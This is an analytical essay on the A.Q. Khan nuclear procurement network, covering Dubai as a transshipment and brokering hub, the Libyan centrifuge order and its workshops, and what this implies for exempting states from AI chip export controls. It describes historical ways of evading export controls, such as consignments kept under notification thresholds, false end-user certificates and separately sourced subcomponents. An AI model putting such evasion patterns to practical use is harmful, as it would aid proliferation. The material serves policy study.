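# Manufacturing, Transshipment and Brokering Hubs in the A.Q. Khan Network, and the Case for Exempting States from AI Chip Controls

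## Background: centrifuge parts, export controls and the uses of a third country

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who built up his country's uranium enrichment programme and then sold the same technology abroad. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and smuggled centrifuge blueprints out of the country. Pakistan could not make all the parts and machines it needed, so for years Khan mainly bought them through a circle of European engineers and traders. From the 1980s to 2003, much of that circle also sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Writers call it the A.Q. Khan network, and much of its business ran through Dubai, Malaysia, Turkey and other places with little or no nuclear industry of their own.

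### Why a centrifuge plant can travel in pieces

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with a few per cent of this isotope, and a bomb needs around 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the isotopes in a uranium gas by their slight difference in weight. Each machine separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them. Much the same equipment can produce reactor fuel or weapons material.

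Thousands of centrifuges require hundreds of thousands of components, many of them casings, pump bodies and similar pieces of precisely machined metal. To a customs officer opening a crate, these could be parts for many kinds of industrial machine. A few parts, above all the rotor, need special metal and equipment and are harder to buy unnoticed. Many manufacturers could make the rest. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, quotes the export control specialist Carlton Thorne as saying that any country with a machine tool shop could supply components on the nuclear control lists.

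A buyer can also acquire the machine tools and metals to make the parts at home, as Iraq did before 1991. Libya's order from the Khan network covered both routes, an enrichment plant and a factory for making more centrifuges.

### Export controls before 2004

An export control is a national law under which a seller needs a government licence to send certain goods abroad. For nuclear goods, the common starting point is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under Article III, paragraph 2, its parties agree not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty does not list the equipment or require anyone to refuse a sale.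 As Blackford points out, it therefore relies mainly on safeguards to prevent proliferation, with export control supporting them.

Fifteen supplier and would-be supplier states met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what the phrase covered. They produced the "trigger list", so called because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. A working paper by the Zangger Committee (2026) sets out the conditions of supply: no use in explosives, IAEA safeguards, and no re-export to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards on the item. Only the re-export condition deals with onward movement, and it would have done little about Khan's customers, since Iran and Libya were both parties to the treaty.

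India's nuclear test of 1974 led seven governments to start a second body, now the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). It published guidelines with its own trigger list in 1978, then was inactive until 1991, while Pakistan did much of its buying. The group became active again because of Iraq, which had put much of its effort into acquiring goods that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build trigger-list items, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2003). In 1992 the group therefore added a list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses.

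Trade in such goods is large and mostly innocent, and the drafters wrote the list narrowly. Most entries set technical criteria so that only the more advanced versions need a licence, as VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) explains. As a result, a buyer who can accept a slightly lower specification may not need a licence.

When a listed item needs a license, the licensing officer relies largely on documents. In an end-user statement, or end-user certificate, the buyer states what the item is for and where it will be, and promises not to put it to a forbidden use. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* also direct officers to consider, among other things, whether the recipient country belongs to the NPT and has safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. A declared buyer in Malaysia, a party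 to the treaty, would do better on that test than one in Pakistan, which never joined. In 2000, according to Blackford, only the United States regularly checked licensed goods after delivery to see whether the buyer's declaration was true.

Catch-all controls cover goods that fall just outside a control list by requiring a permit for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden end use. In 2003 Germany refused to allow the export of aluminium tubing to North Korea, even though its strength was below the NSG threshold, because officials had concluded that it was for centrifuge casings. Some states therefore had such rules before the NSG added a catch-all to its guidelines in 2004. Blackford thought the principle was sound but doubted that new supplier states had the intelligence services and enforcement to apply it. That seems right, since a catch-all depends on somebody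 knowing who the real customer is.

### Clubs of suppliers

The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) are groups of exporting states that agree on common lists of controlled items and implement them through their own laws. Neither has a binding charter. The NSG describes itself as voluntary, and its members do not decide on licences collectively.

The reasoning behind this system was sensible. If only a few dozen countries can make the goods, then control at the source is enough, and every other country need only give assurances as a customer. The supplier groups chose their members on the same basis. All members of the Zangger Committee can supply items on the trigger list, and the NSG put the ability to supply first among the factors it weighed in a candidate. A country that made nothing on the lists had no obvious reason to apply or claim to a seat.

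The NSG's wording was slightly wider than that. Its 2003 account counts "items in transit" towards the ability to supply, so a port state could have qualified on paper. The 40 participants that year included Cyprus, which was not a significant nuclear supplier, but not Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai.

Some states outside the NSG were also reluctant to join. Malaysia, a prominent member of the Non-Aligned Movement, had long criticised the group as discriminatory. Existing members admit new ones by consensus, and each new member gains a veto over later changes to the rules. Some experts proposed that outsiders should follow the guidelines without joining, which the German analyst Harald Müller compared to taxation without representation.

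Turkey joined the NSG in 2000, but membership did not stop the Khan network from having centrifuge equipment assembled there. The clubs' controls still had some effect. The established suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s, and Blackford argues that without at least partly successful controls, Iran and Libya might have had no need of Khan. The controls made it harder to buy openly from the usual sellers, but did much less to stop a seller who placed orders in countries whose governments, before UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, had little clear obligation to examine what crossed their borders.

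### One crate, four kinds of transaction

A third country is involved in a transaction but is neither the origin nor the final destination of the goods. Its role in the transaction determines what its officials can see and what its law covers. For example, a German factory might make a crate of vacuum valves that ends up in Iran through a deal involving Dubai.

- Transit: the ship calls at Dubai on its way to Iran and the crate stays on board. It passes through the port without leaving the carrier.
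- Transshipment: a crane lifts the crate off, it waits a week in a free zone, and another ship takes it on. A free zone is an area with relaxed rules on customs duties, ownership and often inspection. The crate has been on the ground in Dubai but has never entered the customs territory.
- Re-export: a Dubai trading company imports the crate through customs, stores it in the city and later sends it to Iran. Customs has had two chances to look at it, once in each direction.
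- Brokering: a trader in Dubai finds the buyer, arranges the sale and takes a commission, while the crate goes from Hamburg to Iran by another route. Nothing for Dubai's customs officers to inspect comes near them.

If the German exporter's papers name the Dubai company as the end user, the case also involves diversion, which means the goods have gone to a user or place other than the one declared. Diversion can happen with any of the four. In practice the categories blur, and Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks*, warns that imprecise reporting often makes it hard to tell transshipment from transit.

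### What a network leaves behind in a third country

Daniel Salisbury, of King's College London, proposed what he calls a loose typology of how such networks exploit third countries. A third country's role can be manufacturing, transshipment or re-export, or brokering. Salisbury borrows the word "footprint" from business writing, where it usually means physical space. The word is useful here because the roles differ so much in what they leave for an inspector to find.

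Manufacturing leaves the most traces, because it takes a building, machine tools, metal stock and a workforce, and usually a registered company with a lease, accounts and employees. It is also the less common use of a third country. Salisbury's examples are the factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts for Libya and a Turkish "mini-hub" where workshops turned imported European parts into centrifuge motors and frequency converters. The purpose of such a large operation can still be hidden, and very few people at the Malaysian factory knew the full story of what they were making.

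To transship or re-export goods, a network needs a place to store them and a name for the shipping documents. The goods may take up one warehouse shelf for a few days. The legal trace is usually a trading company, and sometimes there is not even that. Leaked American diplomatic cables named ten Malaysian companies in connection with Iranian procurement, but Salisbury could find only seven of them in the Malaysian company register.

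A broker needs only a desk, a telephone and a bank account to arrange a sale, and the goods need never enter the broker's country. A law that applies only to goods leaving the country therefore does not cover the broker. To detect brokers, a government has to monitor companies and payments, which is generally the job of different officials from those who monitor ports.

Salisbury's cases include the Khan network, Iranian procurement and North Korean arms marketing, all with a base in Malaysia. He finds that the country's level of development and the personal connections of the people involved often mattered as much as lax regulation. A country without a working government would have had even fewer controls than Malaysia, but it would have lacked precision workshops, regular container service and a bank that a European supplier would trust. A hub is therefore a third country that a network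 uses repeatedly because it offers transport, services or skilled labour as well as light oversight.

It is less certain how much each of these attractions matters, because all the cases come from one country and from networks that were eventually exposed. This matters for policy because a new law should drive the trade away if the main attraction is light oversight, but some of the trade will probably stay and adapt if it is the port and the workshops.

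### AI chips and two kinds of exemption

Much of this vocabulary also applies to AI chips, the processors that do the huge number of calculations needed to train and run AI models. This computing power is called "compute". A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China. Chips are dual-use and easy to ship. A centrifuge has to be where the uranium is, but a customer in one country can use chips in another over a network, which is called remote access. A data centre may therefore hold exactly the chips that its import papers describe, at the declared address, and still serve a customer to whom the exporting government would have refused them. None of the four terms for the crate of valves covers this case, because the chips stay at their declared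 destination.

Most countries make no advanced AI chips. A proposal to exempt them from chip controls could mean two quite different things.

A duty exemption excuses a state from passing and enforcing its own controls. In the example of the crate, Dubai would need no law on re-export or brokering, but the German factory might still need a German licence to sell there. A destination exemption lets goods go to a state without a licence from the exporting state. The German factory could then ship to Dubai without a German licence, whatever Dubai's own laws were. People who say a country has nothing to control because it produces nothing are arguing for a duty exemption, while those who say a country is trustworthy and that requiring licences for it wastes time are arguing for a destination exemption.

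A state can have one exemption without the other. Most dual-use goods move between members of the European Union without a licence, but every member must control what leaves the Union. Where a state has both exemptions, goods can enter without a supplier's licence and leave without a local one, so no licensing officer has to consider the sale.

Before 2004, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had something close to a duty exemption, meaning they were excused from running export controls of their own, though nobody had formally granted it. They were outside the supplier groups, and little bound them beyond the NPT's general wording. They had no destination exemption, which would have let goods be shipped to them without a licence. The NSG applied its trigger-list conditions to exports to participants and outsiders alike, a rule it still states (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), and listed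 dual-use goods also needed a licence. The history of the Khan network is therefore fairly direct evidence about excusing states from running their own controls. It is weaker evidence about licence-free shipment, because it mostly shows how goods got through when a licence was required or when they fell below the lists' thresholds.

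## Dubai becomes the network's trading base, 1976 to 1997

### Buying with a state behind him

Khan's first customer was the Pakistani government, which helped him while he was buying for it. He ran the centrifuge project at Kahuta, near Islamabad, in what became Khan Research Laboratories. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (International Institute for Strategic Studies, 2007) reports that nobody checked his foreign travel from 1976 onwards, and that only the president had the authority to question his imports or exports.

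In *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, Mark Fitzpatrick (2007) told an IAEA audience that Pakistani embassies, particularly in Europe, were central to the buying until at least the late 1990s. Diplomats could send goods home in the diplomatic pouch, which the host country's customs officers may not open. The buyers often paid up to 50 per cent above the market price. When European governments tightened their controls in the late 1970s, Pakistan switched from buying complete units to buying single components, and unfinished pieces that the controls did not always cover. In the 1980s, nuclear equipment could also enter Pakistan among the weapons bound for the Afghan resistance.

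By the middle of that decade Khan was moving from his first centrifuge, the P-1, which had an aluminium rotor, to the P-2. The P-2's rotor was made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and could spin about twice as fast. The change left him with surplus P-1 machines and parts. He was also ordering many more components than Pakistan needed, and it is unclear whether all of the excess reached Pakistan or some was stored in Dubai.

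Selling the surplus also benefited Khan's suppliers. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), Albright and Hinderstein write that Khan's import operation slowly turned to exports, partly to give his foreign partners more business. They list money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western nuclear controls among his motives.

The extent of the Pakistani government's support for the sales is still disputed, and it probably differed from customer to customer. General Zia ul-Haq, president until 1988, reportedly told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians without giving them anything substantial. The next army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, openly favoured cooperation with Iran, but the IISS found no evidence of a clear order to Khan to supply it. Without one, Khan presumably could not count on military aircraft or embassies for deliveries. He needed somewhere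 outside Pakistan to meet the customer, take the money and hand over the goods.

### A family firm with a customer at Kahuta

B.S.A. Tahir was a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. His family started a trading company, SMB Group, in 1980, and he took over its management at about 25, when his father died in 1985. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), whose officers later investigated Tahir, reported that he travelled to Pakistan and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. Through this work he got to know Khan and the European middlemen who were supplying Khan with centrifuge parts. In the IISS's slightly different account, SMB was headed by Tahir's uncle, S. Mohamed Farouq, and imported and exported computers, some of which it sold to Khan.

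Either way, the firm first dealt with Khan as a supplier of ordinary goods. It could move easily into nuclear brokering because the work was much the same. Dealers in computers and centrifuge parts both had to find foreign suppliers, prepare invoices, store stock, book freight and collect payment. SMB lacked the parts, but Khan had a surplus of them. By 1987 Farouq and Tahir were ready to act as his agents.

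President George W. Bush later called SMB Computers a "front" for the network, according to *Nukes 'R' Us* by the Wisconsin Project, an American research group that follows the arms trade. The word is a little misleading, since SMB ran a legitimate computer business until at least 2004. That probably made it better cover than a shell company, because anyone who enquired would have found real stock and customers.

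### The offer of 1987

Iranian officials later told the IAEA that they had turned to the black market in the mid-1980s after failing to obtain most of the nuclear technology they wanted through ordinary contracts. On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuge technology and asked for full confidentiality. The prime minister endorsed the letter on 5 March, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007).

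That year a foreign intermediary gave the Iranians a single handwritten page, which Iran showed to inspectors in 2005. It offered a choice of a disassembled sample centrifuge with drawings, the specifications for a complete plant, or materials for 2,000 machines. The IAEA reports attached to Kofi Annan's *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* mention further items, including vacuum and electric drive equipment, a full set of workshop tools and the means to cast uranium metal. Prices reportedly ranged from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars.

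The casting equipment is the item most suggestive of weapons work. Iran also received a 15-page document on turning uranium gas into metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used for weapon components. Iran maintained that it had not asked for the document and had not pursued the equipment with the network.

Iran says that, of the items offered, it took only components of one or two disassembled centrifuges, with drawings and specifications. It bought a number of the other items directly from other suppliers, and the IISS reports that Khan had given Iran the supplier information it needed. A broker who sells his contacts loses some later commissions but no longer has to ship everything himself.

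It is less certain who made the offer. The IISS reports that Iranian officials met Farouq and Tahir in Dubai and agreed a $3 million deal, and that Heinz Mebus, a German engineer who had long supplied Khan, reportedly attended some of the meetings. In November 2007 the IAEA still had not identified the originator of the handwritten page. Tahir told the Malaysian police that his involvement began only in 1994 or 1995, but he was under investigation and had good reason to give a late date, so his account is weak evidence that he was not involved in 1987.

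Three years later, in 1990, an intermediary offered Iraq enrichment technology and bomb designs on Khan's behalf, for $5 million in advance and a 10 per cent commission on purchases. An Iraqi intelligence memo, which UN inspectors found in 1995, records a promise that goods from Western Europe would travel through a company Khan owned in Dubai. The Iraqis suspected a sting and asked for a sample, and the Gulf War ended the discussions.

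### Two containers for Iran

Iran's engineers struggled with what they had bought in 1987. By Iran's account, the network approached an Iranian company with a new offer in 1993, though the IAEA could not confirm which side had approached the other first. Iranian officials travelled to Dubai to meet Tahir and Farouq, and the two sides agreed on the sale of P-1 designs and components for 500 centrifuges.

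Tahir told the Malaysian police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan to Iran. He said he sent them through Dubai, where they continued on a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. He said the payment, about $3 million in UAE dirhams, came as cash in two briefcases and was kept in an apartment that Khan used as a guesthouse whenever he was in Dubai.

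Pakistan and Iran share a border, so distance does not explain the detour. The detour mixed the goods with a large volume of ordinary trade, and a merchant there could book the ship and receive the money. The police called this transshipment, but their account does not make clear whether it was actually re-export.

A sum of $3 million appears three times in the record, as the price of the 1987 deal, as the first payment on the 1993 deal and as the cash in the briefcases. The last two may well be the same money. The 1987 figure could also be a misdated report of that payment, since $3 million seems a lot for the little that Iran says it received that year.

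Accounts of where the goods came from also differ. Tahir said they were used units from Pakistan. Albright and Hinderstein describe 500 machines that Pakistan had retired or the network had ordered from contractors. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the items, and that the network delivered them to Iran instead between 1994 and 1996. These accounts are compatible if Khan met an old Libyan order partly from his surplus, but nobody has shown that he did.

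The physical evidence suggests that at least some of the delivered machines were used. In 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had made its centrifuges at home. Inspectors then found particles of highly enriched uranium on them, a residue of Pakistan's own enrichment work, and Iran admitted that the machines were foreign. Inspectors also took samples at a site in another country where, according to Iran, the network had stored the components before shipping them. They found no trace of nuclear material. That does not disprove the story, because the crates may have stayed closed, but it shows that inspectors may find little at a storage site ten years later.

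Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 500 P-1 machines could produce in a year only about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb. The machines were more useful as models to copy, but the Iranians complained that even for this their quality was poor. Key members of the network confirmed to the IAEA that it gave the Iranians a set of P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996 to make up for the poor quality. Iran has admitted to 13 meetings with the intermediaries between 1994 and 1999. The network was by then using Dubai to handle complaints as well as orders, and some of the talks on the much larger Libyan order, which began in 1997, also took place there.

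### What Dubai had to offer

Nuclear goods were moving through Dubai before Khan began his sales. In 1982 the West German dealer Alfred Hempel sent 70 tons of Chinese heavy water there; 60 tons went on to India and 10 to Argentina. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such a reactor produces plutonium that a state can use in bombs. In 1983 Hempel diverted about 15 tons of Norwegian heavy water, meant for West Germany, to India by way of Switzerland and Dubai. He also sent India 6.7 tons of Soviet heavy water through the UAE that year, and another 6.8 tons in 1985. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* lists these shipments. Fitzpatrick adds that Hempel often kept each consignment just under 1,000 kilograms, the threshold for notification.

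Pakistan's suppliers also knew the route. In 1983 the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos reportedly tried, without a licence, to export a high-speed oscilloscope to an electrical firm in the UAE, probably for use in Pakistan. In 1985, according to German customs documents, employees of the German company Leybold-Heraeus made enrichment components that went to Dubai through Switzerland and France. French investigators reportedly alleged that these were also for Pakistan.

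The Jebel Ali Free Zone opened only in 1985, so it cannot have drawn Hempel to Dubai in 1982. By then Dubai already had two modern harbours, Port Rashid (from 1972) and Jebel Ali (from 1979). In 1991 the two together ranked as the world's sixteenth busiest container port, with a capacity of more than a million standard containers.

The free zone made it easier for foreigners to set up a company. Firms in it paid no import or export duties and no corporate or personal taxes, and were exempt from the UAE's rules on local ownership and capital. Other emirates began creating their own free zones in 1987, and Dubai added a second one beside its airport in 1996.

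Dubai's speed was another attraction, and it left customs officers very little time to act on doubts about a shipment. The Wisconsin Project's *Dubai*, a profile from the mid-1990s, cites official records showing that cargo could come off a ship, clear the Jebel Ali zone and be on a plane within four hours. Only Seattle ranked higher as a sea-to-air hub. Dubai's air cargo centre advertised that it could unload and reload a Boeing 747 in 90 minutes.

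Goods for Iran did not stand out either, and two more containers on an Iranian ship would have been routine. Dubai re-exported up to 70 per cent of its imports, and almost half of these re-exports went to Iran. Of the city's roughly 600,000 people, about 70,000 held Iranian passports and another 70,000 were citizens of Iranian origin. Ships sailed daily to Bandar Abbas, Bushehr and other Iranian ports.

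The UAE also did not pass a law on strategic goods until 2007. In 1992 an official at the American embassy in Abu Dhabi checked whether the country had any export control laws and replied that "to the best of my knowledge none exists". A few years later American officials knew of some controls, but these covered such things as stolen cars, drugs and works of art. The UAE joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1995, after the first deliveries to Iran, so for most of this period it lacked even the treaty's general obligation.

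One American official described Dubai's customs officers as professional and very willing to act on tips, although Iraqi intelligence was reportedly bribing its way past inspections there by 1998. The larger problem was that the officers had few laws to enforce. Another official, speaking of the American embargo on Iran, complained that "ninety-nine percent of the trade is legal from Dubai's standpoint". An honest officer who opened Tahir's containers and recognised the contents might have had no export control law to apply.

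Khan seems to have used Dubai partly because his contacts were there, which fits Salisbury's later finding about personal connections in Malaysia. He already had a trusted supplier in Dubai, and his first foreign customer was just across the Gulf. Weak law alone does not explain the choice, since most countries outside the supplier groups had little law on the subject, and American officials in the mid-1990s regarded Singapore, Hong Kong, Cyprus and Malta as more established places for diversion.

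### Did the network need a hub?

The political scientist Justin Hastings offered a more general explanation in a 2012 article on the geography of the Khan network. He looked at coordinators, who bring buyers and sellers together and move goods between them. Coordinators with access to state resources can work through diplomats who have some immunity, even in a hostile country, and can send goods home by government aircraft or diplomatic pouch. This lets their operations spread over many countries and still use fairly direct routes. Coordinators without those resources depend on ports, carriers and companies they do not control, so they have to settle where commercial, political and social conditions are favourable, and their business tends to gather in a few places. Hastings treats Khan's purchases for Pakistan as an example of coordination with state backing, and the Libyan order as an example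 of coordination without it.

Khan's dealings with North Korea fit this argument. He supplied centrifuges there in the late 1990s, and the IISS thinks at least some of the cargo probably flew on C-130 transport planes belonging to the Pakistani air force or to charter companies connected with it. Pakistan was already buying missiles from North Korea, so the goods could be hidden among authorised military shipments. None of Khan's foreign associates is known to have taken part. Khan was selling similar machines elsewhere in the same decade, but he apparently did not need Tahir when he could use military transport.

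In *Technology, not Geography, Drives Current Nuclear Trafficking Decision Making* (2013), Stephanie Lieggi replied that the Khan case was a poor guide to later networks. She argued that traffickers choose their methods mainly according to the technology they want, and look for an efficient supply chain much as other traders do. A diplomatic pouch is of limited use for large or complicated equipment. North Korean sellers with state resources and Pakistani brokers buying for their own government's programme still shipped commercially because it was more convenient. A big transshipment hub also gave them what she calls "virtual anonymity".

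Her example of Asher Karni only weakly supports her claim that Pakistani brokers went on using Dubai after the Khan network had collapsed. Karni, a businessman in South Africa, sent 66 triggered spark gaps, switches that can detonate a nuclear weapon, through Dubai to Pakistan. But the Wisconsin Project dates that shipment to October 2003, when Khan's own network was still shipping goods. The case still supports her main point, since Pakistan had plenty of embassies and aircraft of its own.

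Later work has mostly supported her view. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020), a study of trade data, found that companies buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme were more likely than their Indian counterparts to use transshipment hubs. It also noted that the Pakistani firms face strict export controls, which may be the reason. Hastings himself has since put more weight on private business, arguing in *Hybrid Networks and the Future of Proliferation* (2019) that a state can no longer pursue nuclear weapons with its own resources alone and has to rely on private brokers and firms.

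The early traffic through Dubai is also evidence against a strict version of Hastings's original argument. The oscilloscope and the Leybold-Heraeus components were apparently meant for Pakistan while its embassies were buying in Europe, so a hub was useful even to a buyer with state backing. A hub may have been closer to a necessity for the sales to Iran.

Hastings and Lieggi both wanted governments to bring hub states into a control system that had concentrated on suppliers, but they give different reasons to expect results. If traffickers without state help have few places to go, as Hastings argues, controls in those places should hurt them badly. Lieggi's view that traffickers choose hubs for convenience and anonymity suggests that one who loses Dubai will look for another busy port.

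## The Libyan order and the choice of places to make parts, 1997 to 2001

### From surplus machines to a million parts

Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official declined because the country lacked the resources and skilled people to use it. They first reached an agreement around 1990. Libya received some drawings and components in January 1991, but the UN embargo of 1992 left much of the remaining equipment in storage in Dubai. This history comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), which dates Libya's renewed contact with the network to 1995. Tahir remembered Libya making contact in 1997, the year he and Khan met Libyan officials in Istanbul.

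In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for another 200. Khan could supply the assembled centrifuges much as he had supplied Iran, from machines that Pakistan had retired. But workshops outside Pakistan made at least some of the components under contract, according to an October 2004 report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn on a study by Albright's research institute. The aluminium rotors, for example, came from a company in Malaysia. So the network was already paying for manufacturing, though on a small scale.

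In September 2000 Libya received two P-2 centrifuges as samples, one of which lacked the coating that protects a machine from the corrosive uranium gas. It then ordered 5,000 P-2s and later raised the number to 10,000. It also wanted everything needed to run them, including feed stations, vacuum equipment, piping and drive systems. Libya's own engineers had made little progress, and first successfully tested a single P-1, the simpler machine, only around October 2000.

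Each centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so Albright and Hinderstein put the order at about a million parts. They estimate that the finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year.

Pakistan's surplus could not cover an order of this size. The spare machines were mostly P-1s, and Khan could hardly have removed thousands of P-2s from Pakistan's own plant without anyone noticing. Until then, the network had mainly needed places to store and forward existing goods. Now it needed places to make parts, and the locations that suited storage did not always suit manufacturing.

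### Who made what

The network chose each workshop to suit the component and the metal and machines needed to make it. The IAEA names thirteen countries from which firms or other entities supplied the order: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. All but five (Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore and the UAE) appear in the list of Zangger Committee members for 2005 that Blackford reproduces. Most of the countries therefore had a substantial industry, export controls on paper, or both.

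The network turned to Switzerland for the more difficult machined parts. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Tinner prepared some centrifuge components himself, including safety valves, and had several European companies make others. Tinner kept no stock and arranged for the goods to reach Dubai. According to a note introducing the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), the network arranged the supply of hundreds of tonnes of aluminium for making components in Switzerland and Malaysia.

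Turkish workshops supplied the motors and the frequency converters, which turn mains current into the high-frequency current that drives a rotor at a set speed. Assembling them there from imported parts probably helped the network get around export controls as well as cut costs, because a European firm selling one subcomponent would have had little reason to suspect it was for a centrifuge. The report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) names two Turkish suppliers: Gunas Jireh, who had once worked for Siemens, and Selim Alguadis, who had reportedly known Khan since the 1980s. Libya placed its order at about the time Turkey joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

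### South Africa's piping and the rotor nobody could make

A centrifuge plant needs extensive pipework to feed uranium gas into the machines, pass it from one to the next and draw off the enriched product and the waste. The network had this pipework made in South Africa through Gerhard Wisser, a German who owned an engineering firm there. In a 2007 plea agreement, Wisser admitted that he had already made three autoclaves, heated vessels that can turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas, for Pakistan's weapons programme in 1994 and 1995.

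According to DW, a client paid Wisser one million euros to find a South African company that could build a "compact pipework system" for the Libyan order. Wisser and an employee, Daniel Geiges, soon realised that the drawings showed an enrichment plant. Wisser gave the contract to an old friend, Johan Meyer, who owned Tradefin Engineering near Johannesburg. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that Meyer had worked in South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s. He later admitted knowing that the system was for a nuclear plant.

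Reports differ on the size of the system. The Los Angeles Times describes equipment for 1,000 centrifuges, while the Mail & Guardian (2006), a South African newspaper, gives 5,832. The lower figure may refer only to what investigators found at Tradefin. The higher figure is close to Libya's original order of 5,000, and neither would have been enough for 10,000 centrifuges.

Wisser pleaded guilty to charges covering manufacture from 1999 to 2003, but the IAEA places Libya's order after September 2000. The network may have started work on the basis of its talks with Libya, before it had a firm order for the machines.

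Tradefin was also supposed to make the P-2's maraging steel rotor, the most demanding part of the centrifuge. Making it required a flow-forming machine, which presses a metal tube against a spinning form until the wall is thin and even. The South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2007) places the machine's import and re-export between November 2000 and December 2001. Tradefin failed to make the rotors, and the machine went back to Dubai. Wisser allegedly arranged for Tahir to receive the message "The gift has been dispatched with DHL." American investigators eventually found the machine in Libya.

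South Africa passed an act on weapons of mass destruction in 1993 and a nuclear energy act in 1999, and it had an Additional Protocol in force by the time Blackford wrote. The protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider access and requires a state to report exports of trigger-list items. Blackford still doubted that South Africa's controls could detect even major transfers of such items. The Mail & Guardian reports that the conspirators planned to ship the pipework system through Mozambique under a fake contract for water treatment plants in Jordan.

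### Project Machine Shop 1001

Libya ordered a component factory for itself, called Project Machine Shop 1001. Most of the factory's machines came from or through Spain and Italy by way of Dubai. The IAEA found that Libya acquired the workshop in late 2001.

Most of the detail comes from Tahir's statements to the Malaysian police. He said that Peter Griffin, a British businessman with interests in Dubai, drew up the workshop's layout, supplied a lathe and an Italian-made furnace, and twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to go to Spain to learn to operate the lathe. Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland who had once worked for Leybold-Heraeus, allegedly tried to buy pipes in South Africa for the workshop but failed, although Libya had already paid. The police added that the governments of the countries concerned, and some of the companies, did not know what the goods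 were for.

Accounts of the workshop's purpose differ. Tahir described it as a place to make components that Libya could not obtain abroad. Albright and Hinderstein write that the original plan was to make replacements and additional centrifuges once the network had delivered the first 10,000. The workshop might also have had to make components for the original order if the network could not get them made elsewhere. They add that Libya may at some point have decided to make all the components itself.

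The movements of the flow-forming machine suggest that the rotor was one such component. The machine left South Africa by December 2001, about when Libya acquired the workshop, and ended up in Libya. Large quantities of P-2 components began arriving there in late 2002, but the IAEA found that Libya never received any of the rotating parts.

Libyan technicians probably could not have filled the gap soon. A foreign expert had helped them with centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that worked, and Tradefin, whose owner had experience of enrichment, had just failed with the steel rotor. Such a workshop would still have made later controls less useful, because parts made in Libya would not have crossed any border. The last chance to refuse a licence would have come when the machine tools left Spain or Italy.

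The network brought the pieces together in Dubai. Workshops sent finished goods there under false end-user certificates, and the network repacked them and sent them on to Libya. A few deliveries did not go through Dubai. Khan told Tahir that uranium hexafluoride and some complete centrifuges, probably P-1s, had gone by air directly from Pakistan to Libya in 2001 or 2002. Otherwise, the network made parts in many countries and shipped them mostly through Dubai. The argument that traffickers without state backing gather in a few favourable places therefore fits the network's shipping much better than its manufacturing.

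### The search for a factory site

Libya also needed stationary aluminium parts, such as casings and pump bodies. These were easier to make than rotors, but making thousands of each would take a factory with a regular workforce. In the usual account, which Salisbury draws on in his study of Malaysia, the network considered four places in turn for the site.

Dubai was the obvious candidate. Tahir had his business there, the parts would have to pass through anyway, and the UAE, which had no law on strategic goods, had perhaps the least export control of the four places. But the network decided against Dubai because the city had too few skilled workers, and applying for work permits for foreign machinists might have drawn attention to the factory.

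Tahir told the police that he next planned, in 2001, to make components in Turkey with Jireh, but changed his mind, reportedly again because of a shortage of skilled workers. That is odd, since other Turkish workshops were assembling centrifuge motors for the same customer. The shortage may have been of machinists who could run computer-controlled tools at the required volume.

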